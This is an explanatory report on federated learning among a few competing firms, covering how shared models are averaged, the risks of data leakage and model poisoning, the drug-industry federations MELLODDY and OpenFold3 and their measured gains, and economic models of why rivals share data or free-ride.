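# Cross-silo federated learning among a few large firms: incentives, collusion and the security of the shared model

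## What is federated learning, and what changes when the contributors are a few firms?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any party handing its data to the others. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into one shared model and sends it back.

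The name comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones, data that was too private or too large to copy into a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* describes the phones as a loose federation coordinated by a central server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that such systems have since grown to millions of devices and that Google, Apple and Meta all run them in production.

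The same procedure suits a handful of organisations that each want a better model than their own data allow but cannot or do not want to pool their records, such as banks looking for fraud or hospitals building diagnostic models. This report uses "contributor" for a party that trains the model (a "client" or "silo" in research papers) and "coordinator" for the party that combines the contributors' work (the "server" or "aggregator"). A federation is the contributors and the coordinator of one shared model.

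### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, break federated training into rounds of four steps:

1. Every contributor receives the current shared model from the coordinator. At the very start its parameters are random, or left over from some earlier training.
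2. Each contributor trains that model on its own data.
3. Each contributor sends back an update, which is the difference between the parameters after its training and before.
4. The coordinator takes a weighted average of the updates, adds it to the shared model, and the next round begins.

This goes on until the model stops improving or the federation reaches a number of rounds it fixed beforehand. The weights in step 4 follow the amount of data. If wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, uₖ the update from contributor k, nₖ the number of records that contributor trained on, and n the total over all contributors, then

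wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

McMahan and colleagues write this as an average of the contributors' whole models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

Suppose five firms, A to E, have 200,000 records each. Then n is a million and each firm has a weight of 0.2, so a fifth of whatever change it sends enters the model. One parameter starts the round at 1.00. After training separately, the firms propose changing it by +0.10, +0.20, +0.05, +0.15 and 0.00. The weighted average is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.00 = 0.10, so the parameter moves to 1.10, and all five firms start the next round from there. A real model has thousands or billions of parameters, and the coordinator does this sum for each of them.

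The coordinator never sees the records, so without an audit it must rely on each firm's own report of its record count, nₖ. If E reports 400,000 records when it has 200,000, the total becomes 1.2 million, E's weight rises to a third and every other firm's weight falls to a sixth.

Averaging separately trained models can fail if they start from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged them. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why, in step 1, everyone has to start from the same parameters in every round.

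Models of this sort learn by gradient descent, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. If every contributor takes a single step over all its data between exchanges, the weighted average of the steps is exactly the step that one computer holding all the data would have taken. In practice contributors take many steps between exchanges, because this reduces the number of rounds, by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. The average then no longer matches exactly what one computer would have produced. The difference tends to matter most with heterogeneous data, which differ systematically from one contributor to another, as when one bank's customers are farmers and another's are students.

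### Phones and firms

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, gave the two main settings their names. Cross-device federated learning runs on very many phones or similar devices. Cross-silo federated learning runs among a few organisations, or among the separate data centres of one organisation. They contrast the two on a range of points, of which these bear on security:

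| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | up to 10¹⁰ devices | typically 2 to 100 organisations |
| Identity | the coordinator cannot single out a device | each contributor has a known identity |
| Presence | only a fraction is available at any time, and a device will probably take part once | almost all contributors are available in every round |
| Memory between rounds | none, since each round draws fresh devices | a contributor can carry information from one round to the next |
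| Reliability | 5% or more of a round's devices drop out | few failures |
| Who receives the model | possibly hundreds of millions of devices | often only the contributors |

For phones, Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical training round involves 50 to 5,000 devices and a typical run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. The engineering difficulties with phones are slow connections and flat batteries. Firms have wired networks and staff, but they are difficult to coordinate because each has its own file formats, lawyers and approval process for using data, and they often operate under different privacy laws.

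### Two ways to split the data

The weighted average assumes that all contributors hold the same kind of record about different people or things. For example, five banks might each have a table of card payments with the same columns but different rows. This is called a horizontal split, or a split by example.

In a vertical split, or split by feature, the contributors hold different columns about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city whose customers overlap. The bank knows a customer's income and debts and the retailer knows what the customer buys, so a model that used both sets of data could predict more than a model that used only one. To train it, the two companies first have to match their customers, then exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model updates. How they do this depends on the type of model, and sometimes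 there is no coordinator.

The split also affects how much the parties compete. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who use, build or study federations of organisations. One interviewee said that incentives clash less in the vertical case, because companies with different data are more likely to be in different businesses. Firms with the same columns are usually in the same trade. Firms A to E are a horizontal federation, so the weighted average applies to them as it stands.

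### Harm to the data and harm to the model

In a federation, both the confidentiality of each contributor's data and the integrity of the shared model are at risk. Integrity means that the model does what its owners trained it to do.

Keeping the records local protects confidentiality only in part, because updates are computed from the data and can reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model with one input for each word in the vocabulary. Its update changes only the parameters for words that occur in the data, so anyone who reads the update learns exactly which words the user typed. Updates to larger models also leak information, though the leak is harder to exploit. With a membership inference attack, for instance, an attacker can tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. In their technology brief on federated learning (European Union, 2025),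 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency warn against assuming that updates are anonymous.

Integrity fails when a contributor poisons the shared model by training on false data or sending a false update. Avent and colleagues distinguish attacks that make the model worse overall from backdoors, which affect only inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label green cars as birds but handle everything else correctly. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy. Here, "integrity" covers the first two, because both kinds of attack leave a federation with a shared model that its owners cannot rely on.

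The firms themselves tend to worry about confidentiality first. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly named legal privacy requirements as an obstacle, and some had turned to cryptography to address them. What follows is mainly about integrity, because the basic design does nothing to protect it and in one respect makes it worse. When all the data sit in one place, an engineer can compare firm E's records with everybody else's and ask why E's frauds look so odd. In a federation, as the European Union brief points out, nobody can run such a check across sources. The coordinator sees an unusual update and has to guess whether E has unusual customers or is lying. Secure aggregation, which uses encryption to hide the individual updates as well, prevents the coordinator from even seeing that E's update is unusual.

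### Why a few firms are a different security problem

The federation benefits from knowing who its contributors are. An attacker can pose as thousands of phones but would find it hard to pose as a large bank. Avent and colleagues note that a coordinator who knows the contributors can authenticate them and hold them to contractual penalties. All of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees reported that their projects ran under legal contracts. The researchers add that these contracts do not stop an attack. The contracts let the injured parties retaliate, but only if someone notices the attack.

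Taking part in every round makes it easier for a firm to attack the shared model. A firm receives the new model each round, so it can see how far its last update moved the parameters and adjust the next one, whereas a phone may get only one chance to send a false update and never learns its effect. Research on members that drop out without any intent to attack gives some idea of how much timing matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) simulated federations of four to ten organisations that learned to classify small photographs, and let one member take part in only two rounds out of twenty. In the basic version with four members, that member held about 41% of the images, including about four fifths of those in one of the ten classes. The shared model improved sharply while the member took part and lost the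 gain within a few rounds of its leaving. The member's two rounds helped most when they came last, because no later rounds could undo the gain.

Stricker and colleagues studied crashes among honest members, using small models. But a false update should fade or persist for much the same reasons as a true one, and a firm that is always present can choose to send its worst update at the end of training. Stricker and colleagues also found that, on the ten-class photographs, the shared model scored too well when the missing member was also left out of testing, because the test then lacked the examples the model had become bad at. In a federation the contributors do much of the training and testing, so a dishonest one can distort both.

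Each contributor also carries more weight when there are only a few. In a round of 1,000 phones with equal data, each phone has a weight of 0.001, and a phone that takes part once in 500 such rounds supplies one of 500,000 updates. Firm E supplies one in five updates in every round. Avent and colleagues write that an attacker who controls one contributor may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous impact among organisations.

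Unlike phone owners, who gain nothing when a stranger's keyboard predicts the wrong word, competing firms may have a motive to damage the shared model. Firm E sells against A, B, C and D, so it could benefit if the model serves them badly, though E uses the same model, which limits how much damage it would want to do. A milder temptation is to free-ride by taking the shared model while contributing little. The coordinator may not be neutral either. Kuo and colleagues found that a single trusted party ran every federation they heard about, and that this was mostly the member that led the consortium, so firm A might be adding up its own competitors' updates.

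Huang and colleagues rate poisoning as a smaller problem among organisations than among phones, because an outsider will find a company harder to take over than a phone. They also cite experiments in which poisoning had little effect on cross-silo training. The point about outsiders seems right, but it applies less when the attacker is itself a contributor, since a rival inside the federation has no need to break in. Whether the damage would be small has to be calculated and tested, and depends heavily on how many contributors share the total weight.

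The number of organisations in cross-silo learning varies widely. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts it at as few as two, but more often dozens or hundreds. With a hundred equal contributors, each has a weight of 1%, which is closer to the weight of a phone in cross-device learning than to the weights of firms A to E. A federation of a few large firms is the most concentrated form of cross-silo learning, so a finding about a hundred hospitals may not apply to it. Kuo and colleagues complain that many papers use the terms cross-silo and cross-device interchangeably or never say which setting they mean.

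Assuming that the firms are equal in size is realistic, since Kuo and colleagues report that federations tend to form among organisations of similar size. A small member would gain the most from the shared model, and the larger ones resent that. Most of the projects their interviewees described used little data and small models, so it is less realistic to assume that the firms' projects are large. One researcher who had worked on a failed finance project thought the first major federation in that industry would have to come from two big banks. If the banks were equal in size, each would have a weight of one half.

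## Which rival firms train models together, and what have they gained?

The clearest records of competitors training a model together come from the drug industry. Ten drug companies did so from 2019 to 2022 in a project called MELLODDY, and by September 2026 five had finished a second, more ambitious model. Both projects began because a company that wants to predict how a new molecule will behave has decades of laboratory results to train on, but only its own. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the companies treat these results as trade secrets, since patents do not yet cover most of them, and will not share them with each other.

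### MELLODDY: ten companies, one trunk

MELLODDY stands for Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European public-private research fund, paid for part of the project. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which took part, counted 17 partners at the launch. Ten were drug companies, including Amgen, Bayer, GSK, Novartis and Janssen (the drug arm of Johnson & Johnson), and the others included two universities and several technology firms.

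The companies trained on the results of assays, laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as how strongly it blocks a certain protein. For the main prediction tasks they had about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 assays on some 20 million molecules. They also trained on about two billion cruder measurements from automated screening, which tests each molecule at a single concentration, but left these out when they scored the results. Even so, far less than 1% of the possible pairs of molecule and assay had a value, because no company tests every molecule in every assay.

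These data do not fit the simple weighted average that firms A to E use. All ten companies could use the same kind of input, a "fingerprint" that records which small chemical fragments a molecule contains. But their outputs differed, because they rarely ran the same assays, and even two companies interested in the same protein usually tested it by different protocols.

MELLODDY's answer was to split the model in two. The lower part, the common trunk, turns a molecule's fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers that summarises whatever about the molecule is useful for prediction. The upper part, the head, turns that list into one prediction per assay. If x is the fingerprint, then

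h = σ(W₀ · x) and ŷₖ = Wₖ · h

where W₀ holds the parameters of the trunk, σ is a fixed non-linear function, h is the summary, and Wₖ holds the parameters of company k's head. The companies trained W₀ together. Each trained its own Wₖ and never sent it anywhere, so Bayer's head contained predictions for Bayer's assays only, and nobody else learned even what those assays were. What a company gained from the other nine was a better summary h, learned from many more molecules than it had itself. The platform also allowed several companies to share a head for tests they all buy from the same outside laboratories.

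The companies exchanged updates much more often than in the scheme Google designed for phones. Each company sent an update after every batch of data, and secure aggregation hid the individual updates from the coordinator. A model needed around 20 passes through the data, each with 50 or 80 batches, so training it took about 1,000 to 1,600 exchanges. Oldenhof and colleagues identify this traffic, along with memory, as the main bottleneck. They also assumed that no company had a reason to sabotage a model it needed itself.

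By default, MELLODDY weighted each company's updates by how much data it had, as with firms A to E. The platform could also scale the updates so that the companies counted more equally. The default produced a better shared model than the more equal schemes, although those seem fairer. As a result, the companies with the most data had the most influence on the model.

In the third and last year, the ten companies trained 219 models or variants on the platform. One pass through the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so training a single model took between a day and a half and eleven days. Computing cost $1.189 million that year, or roughly $119,000 per company if they had split it evenly. That excludes staff, who may well have cost more. Each company had to run its own part of the system, no outsider could log in to fix a fault, and one company's mistake could force everyone to repeat work.

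### What the 4%, 2% and 10% measure

All ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone. Oldenhof and colleagues sum up the typical gain as 4% for classification (is this molecule active in this assay or not?), 2% for regression (how active is it?) and 10% for the range of molecules on which the model gives confident predictions. It would be easy to read these as "4% more correct answers". They are something else, the share of the distance to a perfect model that the federation closed:

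gain = (federated score − single-firm score) / (1 − single-firm score)

For classification, the score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of molecules flagged as active that are active, and recall is the share of active molecules that the model flags. A model that flags every active molecule and no inactive ones scores 1. A review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, gives single-firm scores between 0.6 and 0.8. For a company in the middle, at 0.70, the gap to a perfect score is 0.30. The federated model closes 4% of that gap, or 0.012, and so scores about 0.712.

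The regression models are scored by R², the share of the variation in the measured values that the model accounts for. The single-firm models scored 0.3 to 0.4. Closing 2% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 would raise a model from 0.35 to 0.363. These gains are small, and the regression models in particular remained poor.

The third figure is less clear. It is based on conformal efficiency, which is roughly how often a model can give a single answer while keeping its error rate below a fixed limit. Oldenhof and colleagues plot it on the same distance-to-perfection scale as the other two, but they also describe it as a plain difference in efficiency. They report 10%, while the review reports 12%. Both values are larger than the other two figures, which makes sense because a company that has never worked on a family of molecules gains the most from others that have.

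The gains also varied across MELLODDY's 40,000 assays, which an average doesn't show. In *MELLODDY*, the project's main results paper, Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) report markedly higher improvements for assays of safety and of pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, spreads and clears a drug. This is probably because every company has to ask much the same questions in these areas, whichever disease it works on. Heyndrickx and colleagues also found that adding data kept helping, but by less and less.

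If gains flatten in this way, with each extra batch of data helping less than the last, a company that starts with a great deal of data has little to gain from everyone else's. Amsen's *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, as saying that companies that put in a lot of data "didn't get much out" and those that put in a little got more. This is consistent with the finding that all ten companies improved, because the big contributors improved too, but only a little, even though their data had shaped the model the most.

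After training, each company compared its own models with the federated ones and kept whichever worked best for each assay, so it could at least not end up worse off.

### The Federated OpenFold3 Initiative

The second federation worked on a different problem, with a model that needs far more computation. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to know where and how. AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a molecule bound to it, a task called co-folding. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University leads OpenFold3, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold3. Both models were trained on public structures, few of which contain a drug. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 include an approved or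 experimental drug.

Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated learning software, coordinates the AISB Network, a group of nine drug companies that choose project by project whether to take part. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded the OpenFold3 project, and Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined. Robin Röhm, who heads Apheris, told Science News in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that each company would train on about 4,000 to 8,000 protein-drug pairs from its own library. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports a final total of 20,167 structures, or about 4,000 per company, which roughly triples the number of drug-related structures available for training.

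The five started with a preview version of OpenFold3, already trained on the public archive, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on new data. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the run. Each member used 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, 80 in all, for close to a month. They exchanged updates only every ten training steps because the model was too large to send after every batch over the slow connections that the companies' security rules allowed.

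The five companies trained in synchronised rounds, with no company starting a new round until all had finished the last. Apheris chose this so that each would contribute equally and no faster company would pull the model towards its own data. The drawback is that every round lasts as long as the slowest company takes. If one company takes 24 seconds longer per round than the rest, 500 rounds take over three hours longer, and if one company's system fails, the whole run stops. Before training, the companies also had to agree on one format for their structures, because each had its own file types, naming rules and quality standards. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易), calls this the hardest part of the project.

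One real federation closely resembles firms A to E. Its five members are known competitors with equal computing power. They take part in every round, and each supplies about a fifth of what goes into the model.

### What the five companies got

Each company held back some of its structures for testing, 1,056 in all, from projects that the other four were unlikely to have worked on. Apheris then measured how often each model's predictions came close to the structures found by experiment, using two tests. A prediction passed the first if the distances between neighbouring atoms in the contact zone between protein and drug scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for accuracy. It passed the second if it placed the drug within two ångströms, about the width of an atom, of its position in the experimental structure. Nearly all the figures below come from Apheris, which has a product to sell. The Boltz-2 figures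 are those reported by 网易.

| Model | Contact zone right | Drug in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 preview, before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the strongest public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The averages for the public models are from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*. Apheris advertises a lead of 11 percentage points over the strongest public model "on both accuracy metrics", but elsewhere on the same page it gives 11 points on one and 10 on the other. The table supports the second claim, with leads of 11.2 points for the contact zone and 10.3 for the position of the drug.

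In structure prediction, the federated model placed the drug correctly in about 494 of 1,056 cases, up from about 305 for the model it started from, but still fewer than half.

Much of this gain came from the private structures, not just from more recent public data. When the team fine-tuned the same starting model on only public structures up to November 2025, it did clearly worse than the federated model, according to NetEase (网易). The federated model also improved on a task it had not been trained for. On 443 complexes of several proteins, the share of well-predicted contacts between proteins rose to 62.6%, from around 40% for the public models.

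The OpenFold3 and MELLODDY gains are measured from different starting points. MELLODDY compared its models with what each company could do with its own data, whereas the OpenFold3 figures start from a model that had seen no private data. On MELLODDY's scale, going from 35.6% to 52.1% closes 26% of the gap to a perfect score, and going from 28.9% to 46.8% closes 25%, against MELLODDY's 4% and 2%. A company deciding whether to join needs to know how far the federated model beats one fine-tuned on the company's own structures alone. Apheris says the federated model beat every one of those as well, but its headline figures are comparisons with the public models, and the lead over a company's own model must be smaller if fine-tuning alone helps at all.

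The test set consists of the members' own structures. AbbVie's test projects may have been new to the other four companies, but the model had trained on AbbVie's other projects. The test is therefore fair for AbbVie, which will use the model on its own next project, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would work for a company outside the federation. NetEase (网易), whose article follows a news report in *Nature*, also notes that the team had not yet run the model on public benchmarks or compared it systematically with the newest generation of rival models. The only outsider it cites is Gabriele Corso, the head of the company behind Boltz-2, who found the result plausible because his firm had seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' private data.

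Better predictions also still leave much work to do before there is a medicine. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News in 2025 not to expect dramatic changes yet. Aled Edwards, who runs a public research consortium, told Amsen that a new medicine takes 10 to 20 years from the discovery of its target, and that AI may shorten the first year to six months.

### The companies that came back

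Some members signed up again, which is perhaps better evidence of a benefit than any benchmark. In AISB Bind, which Apheris launched after the OpenFold3 results, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to its target protein. A company would use the model to search large libraries of molecules by computer and to improve the promising ones. The four companies are contributing structures, measurements of binding strength, and bulk results from automated screening. The project is still running and has no results yet.

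Three of these four had just finished the OpenFold3 project. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson (through Janssen) had taken part in MELLODDY. Astex and Takeda are not among the founding members of AISB Bind.

Eli Lilly built its own federation, TuneLab, which lets small biotechnology companies use models trained on Lilly's data. In return, they let Lilly train those models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. FAITE, a project whose members include Amgen, is running a five-company pilot on antibodies and similar drugs.

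Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to "get together to generate data and put it in the public domain" than to use federated learning. He argued that existing data, however well combined, cover only the molecules that drug companies have already cared about. OpenBind, a British-led project, plans to publish half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached. If it succeeds, the 20,167 private structures behind the federated OpenFold3 will look like a much smaller advantage.

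### Banks and other industries

Outside pharmaceuticals, there is little evidence on competing firms. Oldenhof and colleagues mention uses in car making and, more often, in health care, but say real deployments were much scarcer than academic papers, most of which artificially split one data set and treat the pieces as if they had different owners. Fraud detection seems a natural use for banks, since a fraudster can move from one bank to the next and each bank sees only part of the activity. But the finance researcher interviewed by Kuo and colleagues described the industry's first major federation as still to come, and there are no bank results comparable to MELLODDY's scores for the drug companies.

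### Who runs the federation and who gets the model

MELLODDY had ten contributing companies, the OpenFold3 project had five and AISB Bind has four, so all three are small even for cross-silo learning. If the companies were weighted equally, each one in AISB Bind would contribute a quarter of the shared model.

The drug companies had an outside firm combine their model updates, whereas in most of the consortia Kuo and colleagues heard about, a member did this. Owkin, which makes software for this purpose, ran the central server in MELLODDY. Apheris, which describes itself as "neutral by design", runs it in the AISB Network. Neither competes with the members in selling drugs, which removes one obvious motive for tampering. But both have an interest in their projects appearing successful, and Apheris is also the source of most of the published results on the OpenFold3 project.

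The members keep the resulting models. Only the drug companies could read MELLODDY's combined trunk, and each had a head that no one else had. For a while it was less clear who would get the improved OpenFold3. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone. But according to a 2025 report in *Nature*, quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, there were no plans to make the model available beyond the member companies, and Apheris states that by contract the weights belong to the members who took part. The original OpenFold3 is still free for anyone to use, but the version trained on 20,167 private structures is not. Joining therefore gives a company an advantage over those limited to the public model, though it shares that advantage with four competitors.

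## Why would a firm help to improve its rivals' model?

A firm that joins a federation gets a better model, but so do the competitors it trains with. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives the example of a city with a few large taxi companies, each with records of its own trips. If they trained a model on everyone's trips, they could all schedule their drivers better, so each company has to judge whether it would gain more from its own improvement than it would lose from its rivals'.

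This section is about how much a firm chooses to contribute. A firm can train on all, some or none of its records and still send only honest updates. Deliberately sending false updates is a separate decision with other motives.

### When the firms sell the model itself

The dilemma is sharpest when the firms sell the model's predictions. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) describes two companies that sell predictions to the same customers. All the customers prefer the better model, but some would pay more for it than others. Suppose the stronger firm's model has a quality of 0.8 out of 1 and the weaker firm's 0.5. At the prices the two firms settle on, the stronger firm earns 0.105 and the weaker one 0.016, where 1 is the revenue if every customer paid a price of 1.

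If two firms train together and both reach 0.9, customers have no reason to prefer either. Each undercuts the other until the price falls to zero, and both earn nothing.

Both firms earn more if only the weaker one helps. If the stronger firm's model reaches 0.9 while the weaker firm's stays at 0.5, the stronger firm's revenue rises to 0.135 and the weaker firm's to 0.019. The weaker firm gains because its rival has moved upmarket and competes less on price. Werner and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the stronger firm improves as far as it can, and the weaker firm improves as fast as it can without reducing the stronger one's revenue. This requires honest reports from both firms and a different model for each, whereas ordinary federated learning gives everyone the same model.

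### Who has enough data to be worth helping

Most firms in a federation sell something else, such as medicines or taxi rides, and use the model to make it better or more cheaply. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the model lowers the cost of each unit sold:

c(n) = a + b / n^β

Here n is the number of records the firm can train on, a is the unit cost with a perfect model, and b sets how much a better model can save. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for harder tasks. The parameter γ measures how similar the firms' products are and equals 1 when customers cannot tell them apart.

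Suppose two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Firm 1 gains from full sharing if

(2 − γ) · [1/n₁^β − 1/(n₁ + n₂)^β] > γ · [1/n₂^β − 1/n₁^β]

The left side reflects what firm 1 saves by training on both firms' data. The right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up by raising its rival to its own level. If the firms have equal amounts of data, firm 1 has no advantage to give up, so the right side is zero and sharing is profitable. If firm 1 has much more data, the right side is large and firm 1 refuses to share. When the firms compete on price instead, 2 − γ − γ² replaces 2 − γ, which makes the left side smaller. If their products are identical, the left side is zero, so equal firms gain nothing from sharing, much as in Werner and colleagues' price war.

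For each set of conditions there is a smallest share of the combined data that a rival must bring to be worth helping. Solving the inequality for a few cases gives:

| How the firms compete | Similarity of products (γ) | Ease of the task (β) | Share of the data the rival must bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| On quantity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25% |
| On quantity | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37% |
| On quantity | 0.8 | 1 | 39% |
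| On price | 0.8 | 0.5 | 42% |

In these cases, the similarity of the products matters much more than the difficulty of the task.

Firms can also agree to share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the smaller firm then shares all its data, while the larger firm shares a fraction that shrinks quickly as the size gap grows. If one firm has 800,000 records, the other has 200,000, γ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then by their formula the larger firm shares about 4% of its records, or 35,000, and receives all 200,000 of its rival's.

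Adding more firms creates a new problem, because some of them can agree to leave others out. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated markets of three and four firms and found that the groups that formed were smaller when the products were more alike or the task was easier. Their profit formula has an unpleasant consequence for firms A to E, which have the same amount of data. All five earn more if they all share than if nobody does. But A, B, C and D earn more still if they share without E, provided that

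γ · (c₁ − c₅) > 2 · (c₄ − c₅)

where c₁, c₄ and c₅ are the unit costs of a firm that trains on the data of one, four or five firms. If γ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the left side is about 0.44 and the right side 0.11, in units of what a firm could still save by replacing a model trained on its own data with a perfect one. Losing E's data costs the other four a little, but it leaves E with much higher costs than theirs.

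Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that all the firms have the same kind of data, that training is free and that the law allows sharing. They offer their model as a guide to what matters, not as a forecast. The drug companies seem to fit it fairly well, because predicting how molecules behave is hard and companies that work on different diseases do not sell rival medicines.

### A contract that keeps market shares fixed

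Sometimes customers choose a firm because its model is good, as with a search engine or a hotel recommendation site. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, treat profit in such a market as the product of two factors. Precision, P(N), is the chance that a visitor accepts the firm's offer, and it rises with the number of records N that the firm can train on. Market share is the chance that a customer visits the firm at all:

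market shareᵢ = P(Nᵢ)^r / (Σⱼ P(Nⱼ)^r + P₀)

The exponent r measures how strongly customers react to quality, and P₀ is the attraction of firms outside the agreement. Sharing always raises a firm's precision but can lower its market share.

Suppose A has 600,000 records, E has 200,000, there are no other firms, r is 1, and precision follows the curve P(N) = N / (N + 200,000). If the two share everything, A's precision rises, but A loses so many customers that its profit falls.

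| | A's precision | E's precision | A's market share | A's profit | E's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Full sharing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.80 | 0.53 | 60% | 0.480 | 0.213 |

The equal-gain contract raises every firm's precision by the same factor, so no firm takes market share from another. The factor is as large as the data allow, so the firm with the most data receives all of the others' data. A receives all of E's 200,000 records. E receives about 29,000 of A's, just enough to raise its precision by the same 6.7%, and both firms' profits rise by 6.7%.

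Colin-Mourre and colleagues then ask whether a firm could do better by declaring fewer records than it has and using the rest in its own model without sharing them with its rivals. Suppose the five equal firms, with 200,000 records each, shared all declared records with one another. E could declare 100,000 and still receive 800,000 from the others. It would then have a million records while its rivals had 900,000, and on the same precision curve its profit would rise by 1.5%.

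Under the equal-gain contract, the number of records E receives depends on how many it declares. If it declares 100,000, it counts as a small firm and receives only 140,000 of the others' records. E then has 340,000 records, including those it hid, and its profit falls by 39%. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that under-declaring never raises a firm's profit under this contract, whatever the other firms declare, as long as each extra record adds less precision than the one before.

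They tested the contract on bookings from the travel site Expedia, with two to ten simulated firms that had 20,000 records between them. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. The measured precision curve did not quite meet the condition for the proof, so they searched for false declarations that would raise a firm's profit. A firm could gain at most 0.04% by under-declaring alone, and at most 1.4% by doing so together with another firm.

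The contract assumes that the firms can exchange data directly. A trusted party collects a copy of every declared record and gives each firm its allotted number of records. Collecting the copies prevents a firm from declaring records that it doesn't have. A federation doesn't pool records, so E could instead overstate its total to gain weight in the average. The members of a federation also share one model, whereas the contract gives each firm a different amount of data to train on. To use the contract, a federation would need to verify record counts and produce models of different quality.

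### Free-riding

Even firms that don't compete may hold back, because contributing costs money. Someone has to clean and label the records and get legal approval, and each record adds some risk to privacy. A firm that free-rides avoids the expense and the risk but still gets the shared model.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, show that a federation can end up with no more data than one firm would have gathered alone. They assume that each firm wants accuracy, pays a fixed cost per record, and stops when another record would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. If A has the lowest cost, it might stop at 200,000 records. If every firm then gets the model trained on A's records, B, C, D and E add nothing, because their costs are higher and another record isn't worth its cost even to A. And if the task is too expensive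 for any single firm to attempt, nobody contributes, although the five could have managed it together.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving larger contributors better models. A firm that contributes no more data than it would have gathered alone gets a model no better than it could have trained itself. Beyond that, each extra record earns the firm accuracy worth slightly more than the record costs, until it qualifies for the full model. For five firms with equal costs, and one simple accuracy curve from their paper, each firm would contribute about 2.4 times as much data as it would gather alone. The total would be 12 times the total under free-riding.

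The scheme uses the entire gain from cooperation to draw out more data, so each firm ends up about as well off as if it had worked alone, and its customers get the better model. Running the scheme also requires knowing each firm's costs and checking that the data are real. It is awkward to use in a federation because every contributor has to receive the current shared model to train it.

Karimireddy and colleagues treat every record as equally useful, whoever supplies it. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study firms whose records differ, and find that self-interest can then be very wasteful. In their example, Alice and Bob each need a model that handles two kinds of case. Suppose 98% of Alice's cases are of the first kind and 98% of Bob's are of the second, and one example of a kind is enough to learn it. If each contributes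 one record, they have a 96% chance of getting both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 records to be 95% sure of getting both, because the second kind is so rare among her cases.

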